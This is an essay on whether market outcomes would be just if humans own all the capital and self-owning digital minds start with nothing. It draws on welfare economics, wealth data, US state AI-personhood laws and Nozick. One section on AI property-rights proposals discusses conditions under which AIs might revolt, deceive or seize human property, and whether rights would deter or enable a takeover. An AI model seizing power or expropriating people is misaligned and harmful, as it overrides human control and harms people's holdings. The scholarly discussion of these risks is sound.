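# Whether market outcomes are just when humans own the capital and digital minds start with nothing

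## The case: humans own the capital and new digital minds own nothing

Distributive justice concerns who should have how much of what a society produces. In a market economy, what people get depends mostly on what they have to sell, including their labour, and the price it brings. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether the result is just when people start with very different amounts to sell and did nothing to earn the difference.

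Suppose that digital minds, meaning minds that run on computer hardware, come to exist in a world where humans already own nearly all the capital. Capital here means everything productive except labour: land, energy, compute (the processors that software runs on), machines and claims on firms. The new minds are free to work and trade, but they start with no property. Nobody robs or cheats anybody, prices adjust, and everyone makes the best bargain open to them. Humans may end up with far more income per head. This case raises, in an unusually pure form, the question of whether such an outcome is just when neither side earned its starting point.

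This case arises only under three fairly strong assumptions. Digital minds must have moral status, so that what happens to them matters for their own sake. They must own themselves, meaning that nobody may sell them, or alter them or switch them off against their will, and that they may sell or withhold their own labour. The law must also let them hold property, make contracts and keep what they earn. It is doubtful that any present AI system meets even the first condition. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026) calls digital minds largely hypothetical for now. It says current systems could have moral status only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems satisfy those theories in some way that is not obvious.

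A being's starting endowment is what it holds before any trade. The external part is property, and the internal part is the holder's own abilities, such as skill, intelligence and stamina. An heir too ill to work has a large external endowment and a small internal one. A new digital mind looks much like a gifted immigrant who arrives penniless, with plenty of ability but no property.

The comparison is imperfect because the immigrant arrives with a body and a brain that nobody else owns, while a digital mind needs a processor and electricity from its first second, and in this case a human owns both. So self-ownership seems to give a digital mind less to start with than it gives a human. This is an inference from the definitions. The philosophical literature on self-ownership developed around beings with bodies, for whom this issue hardly arises.

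A starting point is arbitrary when it is not due to anything the holder chose, did or deserved. Much of a person's starting point depends on the country and family they were born into, and on what that family left behind. Humans as a group also hold the land because they evolved before computers existed.

One could object that people earn much of their wealth. In UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026*, the bank's chief economist, Paul Donovan, describes wealth creation as the reward for hard work or for taking investment risks, though he allows that in times of upheaval it may come from the luck of being in the right place. This seems right about many individuals. A company's founder did something that a digital mind created ten years later did not. But the founder also had a chance that the digital mind never had, and did not earn that chance by being there earlier. So the claim that neither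 side earned its starting point oversimplifies the human side, and theories of justice differ on how far later effort can make up for an unearned head start.

Digital minds also have an arbitrary start, but somebody chooses it, whereas a human's bad start is mostly an accident. The creator (the person, firm or mind that decides to bring a new digital mind into existence) picks the date, purpose and design. The date determines what is left to own, and the design determines the mind's abilities and tastes. The design could even produce a super-beneficiary, a being that gets far more well-being from given resources than a human does. The creator may also profit from giving the mind a bad start. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that developers will have commercial reasons to shape what AI systems want, for instance by training them to express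 a preference for servitude. They compare the possible result to broiler chickens, which breeders have selected to grow as fast as possible.

### A model economy

A small numerical example shows what the market would pay each side. The economy makes a single good, and its output Y depends on capital K and labour L:

Y = √(K × L)

One hundred humans own 400 units of capital, four each, and do not work. Each of n digital minds supplies one unit of labour and owns nothing. Firms compete for capital and labour, so each unit of capital or labour earns its marginal product, the amount that one more unit of it adds to output. The outcome is a competitive equilibrium, meaning that everyone does the best they can within their budget at the going prices, and supply equals demand.

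With this formula, half of output always goes to the owners of capital and half to the workers. Since K is 400, output is 20√n, and each half is 10√n. The n minds split the workers' half, so each earns a wage of 10/√n. The 100 humans split the owners' half, so each receives an income of √n/10.

| Digital minds | Output | Wage of each mind | Return on one unit of capital | Income of each human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
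| 100 | 200 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2,500 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 10 |

With 100 minds, every human and every mind gets 1, although only the minds work for it. With 10,000 minds, output is ten times as large, and each human gets 10 while each mind gets 0.1. The ratio of a human's income to a mind's is the number of minds per human.

Suppose that the hardware and electricity for one mind cost 0.1 units of output. The example assumes that somebody will create another mind as long as the wage more than covers this cost, so creation stops at 10,000 minds, when the wage has fallen to 0.1. The minds then earn 1,000 between them and spend all of it on running costs. They would do best as a group with 2,500 minds, when they would have 250 left over after running costs.

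As the number of digital minds grows, each new one works as hard and as well as the first but has less capital to work with. If the capital consists of 400 machines, 100 minds have four machines each, while 10,000 minds must share them at 25 to a machine. Adding another worker to a machine that already has 25 increases output only a little, and no firm will pay a worker more than the worker adds. An extra machine would relieve much of the crowding, so firms bid up the rent on machines. The owners collect the higher rent without doing anything new.

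This result depends heavily on the stock of capital being fixed. With 40,000 units of capital instead of 400, the wage of 10,000 minds would return to 1. Land is more or less fixed, but people can build more machines and more compute, and Shiller thinks compute is unlikely to be a hard limit on the number of digital minds. How far wages would fall depends on whether minds are easier to multiply than the things they work with. That seems plausible, since copying software is quick and building power stations is slow, but in the example it is only an assumption.

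The example also leaves out saving. A mind that earned 1 and needed 0.1 to run could buy capital with the rest, so the earliest minds might come to own a fair amount. A mind that arrives when the wage is 0.1 would have nothing left to save. The humans' idleness matters little, because at 10,000 minds a human who took a job at the going wage would add only 0.1 to an income of 10.

On the size of n, Shiller estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. Shiller counts systems with outward traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence, so these are candidates for moral status, not proven cases. A few billion digital minds would be closer to the first row of the table than to the last, given a human population of more than eight billion. But Shiller's uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and because creators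 can keep adding minds, it is also unclear how many shares a fair division would need.

The even split between capital and labour is another simplification, and perhaps an optimistic one for people who live by working. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a future in which labour's share of income shrinks greatly. Without redistribution, most income would then come from rents on capital and land, and people who own neither would find it increasingly hard to catch up through work.

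### Humans are not one owner

In the model economy, every human owns the same four units of capital, but actual wealth is far from equal. According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest tenth of the world's people own three-quarters of its wealth and the poorer half own 2%. Fewer than 60,000 people, the top 0.001%, own over 6%, three times as much as the poorer half.

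UBS measures wealth differently, across 56 markets that hold over 92% of the world's wealth, and finds much the same pattern. About 1.5% of adults in those markets have more than a million dollars, and together they hold 48% of the wealth. The 41% of adults with less than $10,000 hold 0.6%.

These figures cover all personal wealth, including homes, and exclude government assets, so they are only a rough guide to who owns productive capital. Share ownership is a closer measure, and the American figures for it are even more unequal. The bottom half of US households by wealth held 1.1% of corporate equities and mutual fund shares in the first quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), which is based on Federal Reserve data. For wealth as a whole, CBS News reported that the top 1% of households held 31.7% in the third quarter of 2025, the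 highest share since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989.

If capital in the model economy is divided according to the global shares, the ten richest humans own 300 of the 400 units and the poorest fifty own eight units between them. With 100 digital minds, each of the ten richest gets 7.5, each mind gets 1 and each of the poorest fifty gets 0.04. With 10,000 minds, each of the ten richest gets 75, each mind gets 0.1 and each of the poorest fifty gets 0.4.

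So the poorer half of humanity starts far behind the minds and ends up ahead of them, while owning almost nothing throughout. Any complaint that digital minds have against humans is mainly a complaint against a small minority of them, and when there are few minds, the poorest humans would have the stronger complaint. An equal levy on every human to give new minds a start would take from people who have almost no capital.

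### What the law allows in 2026

No AI system owns property in its own right. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that, as of September, American law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons with their own rights and duties. Lawmakers in 12 states have introduced bills since 2022 to prevent such recognition, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs.

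Utah's statute, in force since May 2024, is typical of the earlier laws in that AI is one item on a long list. The Utah Code section *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence, bodies of water, weather, plants or nonhuman animals. The code's definition of personhood includes the legal rights of individuals and of persons "other than an individual", so the statute appears to rule out a status like a corporation's as well as one like a human's. Tennessee's law, from April 2026, excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to FastDemocracy's summary of *HB 849* (2025).

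Some newer bills deal with property directly. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to any form of property, including financial accounts and digital assets. Any assets an AI system generated would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*, a 2026 committee bill, has a nearly identical clause.

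Neither state was among the four with a law in September, and Ohio looks unlikely to pass one soon. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline for regulating AI. But James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported that Kentucky state representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot be used to avoid criminal liability.

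These laws change little for now, because AI systems had no rights to lose. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood later. They may also be hard to undo. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) examined the laws and bills of nine states and found no sunset clause or procedure for reviewing the science in any of them.

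The Ohio and Missouri clauses would leave a digital mind without property and, by giving whatever it produced to somebody else, would also take away the use of its internal endowment. A mind that owns itself but starts with nothing is therefore much better off than any AI system is under present law, and the question of its starting share arises only after lawmakers have granted it substantial rights.

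### Proposals to give AI systems property rights

Several writers want the law to move in that direction, mostly because they think it would make humans safer. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that an AI system with no legal standing has little to lose by revolting, whereas one with wages and savings has a stake in the legal order that protects them. If AIs seized what humans own, they would weaken property rights in general, and each AI would have to wonder whether its own property would be taken next. As an illustration, Assadi says the other 49 states could easily take Alaska's wealth but leave it alone, chiefly because taking it would wreck everyone's trust in property.

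Assadi says the argument fails if a single AI outgrows the rest of civilisation, since it would have no other owners to worry about. It also fails if AIs coordinate so well that they can expropriate humans without putting one another's property in doubt. Otherwise, Assadi expects AIs to refrain from expropriating humans even when human labour is obsolete and humans live purely on rents, as they do in the model economy. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, makes a similar proposal but assumes that AIs will want to buy human labour.

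This may well be a sound reason to grant property rights, but it has little bearing on whether the existing distribution is just. Assadi's mechanism works by treating present holdings as settled, so it would protect an unjustly acquired fortune as well as an honest one, as long as everybody expected the protection to continue. It appeals to humans partly because they keep what they have. Assadi also expects companies to train AIs that willingly hand over wages to cover the cost of creating and running them. Such an AI would have the right to own property but might still own very little.

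Others are less sure that property rights would make anyone safer. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat it as an open question whether digital beings should be able to earn wages, own property and make contracts. They argue that these freedoms could reduce an AI's incentive to deceive people and seize power, but could also make a takeover easier by giving AI systems a stronger starting position. AI Frontiers likewise warns that a capable AI might use legal rights to accumulate wealth and influence at everyone else's expense.

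Matthew Barnett, who also favours legal freedoms for AIs, adds a moral argument to the prudential one. He argues that if a mind is sophisticated enough to run its own life, what it is made of is no reason to refuse it the freedoms that a human child gains on growing up. Barnett sees nothing inherently wrong with AIs earning subsistence wages, and compares them to freed slaves, most of whom received no property and had to work for pay. The comparison is awkward because many people think that sending freed slaves into the labour market with nothing was itself an injustice. Humans, too, may one day be able to earn very little by working, but in the model economy they still live well because they own the capital.

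## What the welfare theorems prove about markets, and what they leave out

Each outcome in the model economy is a competitive equilibrium, whether there are 100 digital minds or 10,000. Two theorems of welfare economics, which Kenneth Arrow (1951) and Gerard Debreu (1959) put into their modern form, connect such equilibria with Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Defenders of market outcomes often appeal to these theorems, which are important but show much less about justice than people sometimes suppose.

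### The first theorem

According to the first theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if three conditions hold. All buyers and sellers must take prices as given, so that nobody has monopoly power. There must be a market for everything that affects anyone, which rules out, for instance, pollution that nobody pays for. And whatever people have, there must be some slightly different bundle of goods that they would prefer.

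To prove this, suppose another allocation makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. At the equilibrium prices, the goods it gives to a person who gains must cost more than that person's income, or the person would have bought them already. The goods it gives to everyone else must cost at least as much as their incomes. If they cost less, those people could have bought something just as good and used the leftover money to get something better. So the new allocation costs more than everybody's combined income.

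But total income equals the value of everything people own at the start plus the profits of all firms. Firms have chosen the production plans worth most at these prices, so the economy cannot produce any collection of goods worth more than total income. The proposal is therefore impossible.

In the model economy with 100 minds, total income is 200. Making anyone better off without making someone else worse off would take more than 200, which 400 units of capital and 100 workers cannot produce. Efficiency rules out waste but very little else. Since there is only one good and everyone wants more of it, every division of the full 200 is efficient, including one that gives everything to a single human.

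### The second theorem

The second theorem is a partial converse of the first. Under further conditions, any Pareto efficient allocation can be a competitive equilibrium if a government first makes suitable lump-sum transfers. The size of a lump-sum transfer does not depend on anything the payer or receiver does. A tax on wages is not lump-sum, because people can reduce it by working less.

The main further condition for the second theorem is convexity, which the first theorem does not need (Sen 1985, *The Moral Standing of the Market*). Roughly, convexity means that someone who is indifferent between two bundles of goods likes a half-and-half mixture at least as much as either, and that if two production plans are feasible, so is their average.

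Convexity matters because it guarantees that suitable prices exist. If an allocation is efficient, the set of total goods the economy can produce does not overlap with the set that would be enough to make everyone better off. If both sets are convex, meaning that neither has a dent, then with two goods a straight line fits between them, and its slope gives the prices at which nobody wants to change what they are doing. If either set has a dent, there may be no such line, and then no prices will work.

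Large fixed costs create a dent of this kind. A program may cost a lot to develop and almost nothing to copy, so competition drives its price down to the cost of a copy and the developer never recovers the investment. If companies produce digital minds in the same way, the second theorem applies rather poorly to the industry that makes them. This is an inference from the theorem's conditions.

Where the second theorem applies, it may appeal more to egalitarians than to defenders of existing fortunes. It suggests that a society can choose the distribution it wants, transfer property to achieve it and leave the rest to markets. Sen notes that the socialist economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner did some of the early work on the efficiency of markets.

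### Ownership is an input to both theorems

Neither theorem implies anything about whether people ought to own what they own. In *(Non)-Existence of Walrasian Equilibrium*, Border (2000) follows Debreu in defining a private ownership economy by a list of givens, including each person's starting endowment and share in each firm, along with tastes and technology. If the endowments change, the equilibrium changes, but the first theorem applies equally to the new one.

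If half the capital in the model economy with 100 minds goes to the minds before trading starts, every human and every mind owns two units. Output stays at 200, because a machine works equally well whoever owns it and all the minds still work. Each unit of capital still earns 0.25 and each unit of labour 1, so each human gets 0.5 and each mind gets 1.5.

Both outcomes are efficient. In the original one, humans and minds had equal incomes, although only the minds worked. In the new one, they have equal capital, but the minds have three times the income because they also earn wages. People who care about equal incomes might prefer the original outcome, while people who care about equal starts might prefer the new one. Ronald Dworkin's imaginary auction, in which everyone bids with the same budget, is a more careful version of an equal start. Moving from either outcome to the other would lower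 the incomes of 100 beings by 0.5 each, so neither move is a Pareto improvement, and the Pareto criterion alone gives a society no reason to change whichever distribution it starts with.

In *What Do Markets Do?*, the philosopher Debra Satz uses slavery to show that efficiency has limited moral weight. A slave economy may be Pareto efficient, because abolition would make the slave owners worse off, but that doesn't answer the objection to slavery. If people were entitled to a different distribution of property, the efficiency of the actual one is irrelevant.

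### An efficient economy in which people starve

Standard versions of the theory assume that everybody could survive without trading. Since voluntary trade cannot leave anyone worse off, everybody also survives in equilibrium. But hardly anyone in a modern economy could survive without trading, and Coles and Hammond (1993) drop the assumption in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*. They prove that both theorems still hold, with some modifications, and that people may starve in an efficient equilibrium.

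Their main example is a population of farmers who differ only in how much land they own. To use illustrative numbers, suppose 50 farmers own three fields each and another 50 own none. Growing a bushel of corn takes one field and one unit of labour. Each farmer can supply two units of labour and needs one bushel to live. The 150 fields can grow 150 bushels, 50 more than the farmers need, but this uses only 150 of the 200 units of labour they can supply.

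If all 100 farmers lived, competition for work would drive the wage to zero and the landless would have nothing to eat. By Coles and Hammond's formulas, the labour market clears only after 25 of the landless have starved, leaving 75 farmers who supply 150 units of labour. Each landless survivor earns one bushel, just enough to live on, and each landowner gets two and a half. The landless are all alike, so no difference between them explains who gets work and who dies. Yet the outcome is efficient, because saving the 25 would require taking food from the landowners.

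Dividing the land equally would save everyone and give each farmer one and a half bushels. A two-thirds tax on rents, with the revenue shared equally, would also save everyone, leaving the landless with one bushel each and the landowners with two. Coles and Hammond also find that food subsidies paid for by taxes on rents or wages would save nobody. Growers would charge more, the government would take the extra back in tax to pay for the subsidy, and consumers would face the same prices as before. Coles and Hammond add that the subsidy result depends on land and labour being useful only in fixed proportions.

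Amartya Sen had argued that real famines can work in a similar way. His *Poverty and Famines*, as quoted in a 1981 London Review of Books review, opens by describing starvation as "a characteristic of some people not having enough food to eat". A shortage of food is only one possible cause. Whether people starve depends on how much food they can get with what they own and the wages they can earn, which Sen calls their exchange entitlement.

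Sen's best-known case is the Bengal famine of 1943–44. According to *Relative Deprivation?* (Partisan Review, 1984), at least a million and a half people died, and Sen put the number at about three million. *Relative Deprivation?* agreed with Sen that the famine was a social or economic event, not an agricultural one, even after allowing for wheat imports, rice stocks and population growth. Wartime Bengal was not a perfectly competitive economy, so the famine does not confirm the theorem. But together the two cases make it hard to treat mass starvation as a sign that food has run out or that markets have stopped working.

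Something similar could happen to digital minds, though this is an inference. Suppose the model economy contained 22,500 minds, each still needing 0.1 to run. Output would be 3,000, enough to cover running costs of 2,250 and leave 750 for the humans. But the wage would be only about 0.067, so the minds could not pay for their own electricity. The market would settle after 12,500 of them had stopped running, with the wage back at 0.1 and a total of 1,000 for the humans. Keeping any of those 12,500 running would cost more than that mind added to output, and the humans would have to pay the difference, so the shutdowns are Pareto efficient. Whether they resemble deaths may depend on whether anyone keeps the stopped minds and later restarts them.

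### Do people deserve what their labour and capital add?

A more ambitious defence of markets would close this gap by claiming that competition gives people what they produce, and that people deserve what they produce. In *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), the American economist John Bates Clark argued that a natural law governs the distribution of income and that, if it worked without friction, it would give every agent of production the amount of wealth that the agent creates. Wages would equal the product of labour, and interest would equal the product of capital.

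In the model economy, wages and the return on capital add up to exactly the total output, and nobody seems to take what another has made.

But when the number of minds rises from 100 to 10,000, the wage falls from 1 to 0.1, though no mind works any less. If income measured what each party had created, the arrival of more minds would have made each of the first 100 a tenth as productive, and the owners of capital ten times as productive without their doing anything. It is hard to believe that the arrival of other minds could change what either side deserves by so much.

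But a marginal product measures the effect of one more unit, given everything else already in place. Removing one of the 100 minds lowers output by about 1, which is what that mind earns. Removing 50 lowers it by 59, although those 50 earn only 50 in total, and removing all 100 lowers it by the full 200, although they earn only 100. Output also falls to zero without capital. If labour and capital are each credited with the output that would be lost without them, each is credited with all 200, and the total is twice what was produced.

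Sen made this argument in a 1982 review of a book by the development economist Peter Bauer. In the extracts in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must Read* (2014), Sen accepts that marginal products are useful for deciding where to put additional resources, but denies that they show how much each resource produced. He also observes that an Indian barber may produce no less than a British one but will certainly earn far less.

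Even if capital did create a definite share of output, its owners might not deserve that share. The economist Thomas Nixon Carver made this objection in a 1901 review of Clark's book. Fiorito and Vatiero, in *On John Bates Clark's "Naive Productivity Ethics"*, report that Carver distinguished functional distribution, meaning what each factor of production earns, from personal distribution, meaning what each person gets. Clark's theory concerns the first, so someone could accept all of it and still think that the state should receive the rent of land, or even the return on every machine.

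Fiorito and Vatiero show that this criticism came from economists of very different politics, including several who used the same marginal analysis as Clark. Frank Fetter, who was much more conservative than Clark's radical critics, objected that it is a long leap from what "the impersonal agent" produces to what its owner should receive. Clark was cautious about the point in places, and even asked whether giving people their product is just in the highest sense. But Fiorito and Vatiero think his talk of honesty and rewards leaves little doubt about the answer he intended.

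Replying to Sen in The New York Review of Books in June 1982, Bauer denied having said that people in an open society get their just deserts. Bauer claimed only that incomes are normally earned, not taken from others, and that it is far from obvious why those who produce more should not have more. Bauer added that owning a resource does not make it productive, since somebody has to put it to use. Sen answered that this does not solve the problem, because people can earn more by owning more productive resources without being more productive themselves.

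Sen's argument seems stronger than Bauer's when applied to the model economy. Each human there owns four units of capital and does nothing else. Bauer's remark about putting resources to use might justify paying the people who manage the machines, but the owners receive the return on capital whether or not they manage anything.

The argument is stronger for capital that somebody had to build. Carver conceded that capital would not exist without capitalists, whereas land would exist without landlords. Someone who consumed less in order to build a data centre has contributed something that someone who inherited a field has not. High returns may also be needed to persuade people to build more, but that incentive argument would justify paying owners only as much as it takes to get the data centres built.

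### What it would take to redistribute

If efficiency and marginal products cannot settle who should own what, the second theorem suggests redistributing first and then letting people trade. Sen's 1985 essay shows why this is difficult. To choose a just starting distribution, a government would need to know a good deal about people's needs and abilities, and people who stood to lose by telling the truth would have reason to lie. Economists have designed mechanisms that induce people to reveal how much they value public goods, such as parks. Sen notes that these mechanisms take the initial distribution of resources as given, so they do not help a government find out which distribution would be just.

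Digital minds might make some of this easier, because a government could learn much about the abilities of a thousand copies of one system by testing one of them. But the companies that know most about the system might also own much of the capital, which would give them a reason to misreport its abilities. Both points are speculative.

The other obstacle is political. Arnsperger and De Villé (2002), in *Could homo œconomicus become a revolutionary?*, discuss Sen's remark that the second theorem might belong in "a revolutionary's handbook". A government would need enormous power to move half of all capital from one group to another, because the present owners are unlikely to consent. Bauer objected to egalitarian policy on much the same grounds, arguing that any ambitious version requires coercion. The problem would be especially severe in the model economy, because both the owners and, at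 least at first, the government are human.

Redistribution can also reduce total output. Moving half the capital to the minds did not reduce output in the example because the stock of capital was fixed. Suppose instead that the owners saw the transfer coming and built only 300 units. With 100 minds, output would be about 173 instead of 200. If the minds then received half the capital, each would get about 1.3 and each human about 0.43, compared with 1.5 and 0.5 when the stock was fixed. The minds would still be better off than with no transfer, when each got 1. A surprise transfer would avoid the loss of output the first time, but owners would presumably expect another.

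These costs vary greatly with the method. A tax on land does not reduce the amount of land, while a tax on earnings may well reduce how much people work. Coles and Hammond report that in a second model, where people choose how much to work, redistributing property allows more people to survive than a welfare programme financed by an income tax.

Efficiency is also a reason to use markets. Suppose an official assigns 50 minds to 300 machines and the other 50 to the remaining 100 machines. Output is then 193 instead of 200, and the lost 7 could have gone to anybody. Firms competing for machines would correct the mistake without any official noticing it, because machines earn more where they are scarce. Wasting output does nothing for justice, and in a poor economy it could lead to deaths.

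Some economists defend markets more for the freedom they give people than for their efficiency. Sen's *Markets and Freedoms* judges competitive markets by what they contribute to individual freedom and where they fall short. Satz argues that markets let people choose their own work and leave a bad employer, and cites Adam Smith's view that commerce had freed people from "servile dependency" on the great landlords. This suggests that for a digital mind whose creator also owns the processor it runs on, being able to move to someone else's processor could matter more than a modest rise in pay. But that freedom is worth little if every owner offers the same bare living.

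Economists can accept the welfare theorems without believing that market outcomes are just. Qizilbash (2018), in *The market, utilitarianism and the corruption argument*, says that the standard case for markets in welfare economics is based on their efficiency, and that economists usually add that efficient outcomes can be inequitable. Economists recognise both efficiency and equity as values, but the theory contains no rule for weighing one against the other.

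### Newcomers who never stop arriving

So far we have assumed a fixed, finite population. The proof of the first theorem adds up everybody's income, which works only if the sum is finite. In 1958 Paul Samuelson described an economy where the sum can be infinite. A new generation arrives in every period and lives for two periods. Only the young have food, and it can't be stored. The old have nothing to offer the young, so there is no trade and everyone goes hungry in old age.

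If every young generation gives some of its food to the old and receives the same from the next generation when it is old, everyone can gain, including the first old people, who receive food without having given any. This works only if new generations never stop arriving, since a last generation would give food and get nothing back. So a competitive equilibrium can be inefficient even without monopoly, pollution or fraud.

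In economies with capital, the corresponding failure is that people save too much. The usual condition for avoiding this is an interest rate above the rate of population growth (Schoonbroodt and Tertilt 2013, *Property rights and efficiency in OLG models with endogenous fertility*). Digital minds could multiply very fast, but a burst of copying would not by itself cause oversaving, because the condition concerns the long run.

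### When somebody chooses the population

A deeper problem arises when somebody decides how many people there will be, because the Pareto criterion compares how the same people fare in two situations. Pérez-Nievas (2023) explains in *Efficiency with endogenous population growth* that the criterion cannot rank situations with different populations, because we cannot know whether people who are alive in only one of them are better off than if they had never been born.

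Golosov, Jones and Tertilt proposed two extensions of Pareto efficiency in 2007. An outcome is A-efficient if no feasible alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off, counting only people who are alive in both outcomes. P-efficiency counts all potential people, including those who are never born, so it requires an assumption about how well off the unborn are.

Schoonbroodt and Tertilt use these definitions to show that efficiency can depend on whether parents have a claim on what their children earn. In their simplest example, parents live for two periods and want only to consume. Raising a child costs something in the first period, and in the second, firms combine the parents' savings with the children's labour to produce output. The model economy's production formula is a special case of the one they use.

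If children own all their earnings, parents have no reason to have children. With no workers in the second period, the parents' savings produce nothing, and the parents have nothing to live on. If parents can claim part of each child's wage, children become an investment like any other and the parents are better off. The children are better off too, if living on the rest of their wages is better than never having been born. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt trace the failure to a missing market, because a child cannot promise before birth to repay the cost of its upbringing and has no reason to do so afterwards.

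A digital mind that owns itself is in much the same position as these children, though this comparison is an inference. In the model economy with 100 minds, a 101st would add almost exactly 1 to output and earn almost exactly 1. It would also raise capital income by about 0.5 and lower the other minds' total wages by about 0.5. The existing population as a whole would gain almost nothing, so whoever paid to create the new mind would probably lose money unless they owned a great deal of capital or kept part of the newcomer's wage. If digital minds fully own themselves, humans may therefore create few of them.

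Whether that would be a loss depends on how one counts the newcomers. If there are 10,000 minds instead of 100, and we leave aside the cost of creating them, the 100 humans gain 900 in total and the first 100 minds lose 90 in total. Satz describes Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, a weaker standard than Pareto's, under which a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. The economy with 10,000 minds easily meets this standard. If the humans actually paid the 90, it would also be better by the standard of A-efficiency, since nobody alive in both cases would lose and the humans would still be 810 ahead. The poverty of the 9,900 newcomers, who earn just enough to keep running, would not count.

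Pérez-Nievas reports a similar finding by Cordoba and Liu (2022), who show that when resources are fixed, both A-efficiency and P-efficiency lead to Malthusian stagnation, in which extra people absorb whatever the economy gains. P-efficiency gives this result because its users usually assume that being unborn is worse than any actual life, so every extra life counts as a gain. Both kinds of efficiency look like poor guides to how many minds to create.

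Pérez-Nievas replaces that assumption with a threshold. A new life must be at least as good as the lives of others in the same generation, or adding it may make things worse. With this change, many outcomes in which children keep their full rights are P-efficient, and those rights need to be altered only when people save too much. If the first 100 minds and the later 9,900 belong to one generation, creating the later minds to live on 0.1 while keeping the first 100 at 1 would no longer count as an improvement. But the threshold is a judgement about which lives are worth adding, and it does not follow from the welfare theorems.

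## Entitlement theory: holdings are just if their history is just

The welfare theorems take ownership as given, so anyone who thinks a market outcome is just needs another reason to believe people were entitled to what they brought to the market. Robert Nozick (1974) offered the best-known one in *Distributive Justice*, a chapter of *Anarchy, State and Utopia*. Under his entitlement theory, a holding is just if it came about in the right way, however much or little anyone else has.

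The theory has three principles. Justice in acquisition covers how someone may come to own something unowned. Justice in transfer covers how ownership may pass through exchange or gift, but not through theft or fraud. Rectification covers what should happen when someone has broken either of the other two principles. Nozick also accepts a Lockean proviso, the condition that taking something unowned must not leave others badly off, but thinks free markets easily satisfy it.

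Nozick compares just transfers to valid steps in a logical argument. Just transfers from just holdings lead only to just holdings, in the same way that valid steps from true premises lead only to true conclusions. But a statement is true if someone could validly derive it from true premises, even if no one does. A thief, by contrast, does not gain title to stolen money merely because the victims could have chosen to give it away. So humans hold the world's land and compute justly only if they actually came to own them by fair means.

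### Historical principles and patterns

Nozick contrasts this historical view with end-state principles, including those of welfare economics, which judge a distribution only by who has how much. *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, the philosopher Eric Mack's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares three possible sets of incomes for the same three people: 12, 10 and 9; 4, 22 and 13; and 20, 8 and 8. A utilitarian would choose the second, which has the largest total, and an egalitarian would choose the first. Mack then supposes that the person with 4 is a slave of the person with 22, who employs the third as an overseer, and that the slave would have 20 if freed. Nearly everyone would want to know this before choosing, and no one could learn it from the incomes alone.

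A patterned principle distributes holdings according to some feature of people, such as moral merit, need, effort or marginal product. Such a principle can take account of history, since merit depends on what people have done. Nozick still rejects patterned principles, because people acquire things in too many ways for the result to fit a pattern. Some earn wages, some win bets, and others live on gifts or interest.

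Nozick therefore does not need John Bates Clark's claim that people deserve their marginal product. The fall in wages as more minds arrive is a problem for Clark's claim, but *Anarchy, State and Utopia* grants that what an ability earns depends on what other people can do and what buyers want. On Nozick's view, the lower wage is just if the firm was entitled to the money and the mind freely accepted the wage.

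### Wilt Chamberlain and the owner of a processor

In his most famous argument, Nozick tries to show that nobody can keep a society's distribution to a pattern without constantly interfering in people's lives. He starts with whatever distribution seems just, say equal shares. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of every ticket. A million people come to watch, and Chamberlain ends the season with $250,000, more than anybody else has.

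The fans were entitled to their money, because the first distribution was just by assumption, and they chose to spend it this way. People who stayed at home still have what they had before. If the new distribution is unjust, somebody has to explain how the injustice arose. To restore the pattern, a government would have to stop people from spending their shares as they like, or keep taking back what others had freely paid them. Mack quotes the philosopher Hillel Steiner's quip that patterned theories "create rights to interfere with the rights that they have created".

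The argument works the same way with compute. Suppose that 100 humans and 100 digital minds start with 10 units of wealth each. One human's share includes an unusually good processor, and each mind pays that human 1 unit for time on it. The owner now has 110, each mind has 9, and the other 99 humans still have 10. A mind needs some processor to keep running, so the payments might not have been fully free, but assume that ordinary processors are cheap. If the equal shares were just, it is hard to see whom the owner has wronged.

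But this version begins with equal shares, whereas the model economy begins with humans owning all 400 units of capital. The argument shows at most that a just start can lead to a very unequal result without any injustice, not that the model economy's start was just.

Critics also doubt that the argument works even from a just start. Nozick dismisses the idea that people might maintain a pattern voluntarily, because they would all have to want it, know which purchases upset it, and coordinate. The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied in his 1977 essay *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*. According to the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2005), he argued that each fan might prefer an equal society but see no point in boycotting the game on their own. A tax approved by voters would let the fans enjoy the game while limiting differences in wealth.

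John Rawls, Nozick's main opponent, proposed the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off group. He meant it as a guide for designing institutions, not for correcting each day's transactions. In his view, people earn their money knowing what taxes apply, so a 70% tax on Chamberlain's $250,000 takes nothing he had an unconditional claim to. Mack objects that governments would have to keep changing the rules as the economy changed, in ways that nobody could foresee. This objection would be stronger if the number of digital minds grew a hundredfold within a few years.

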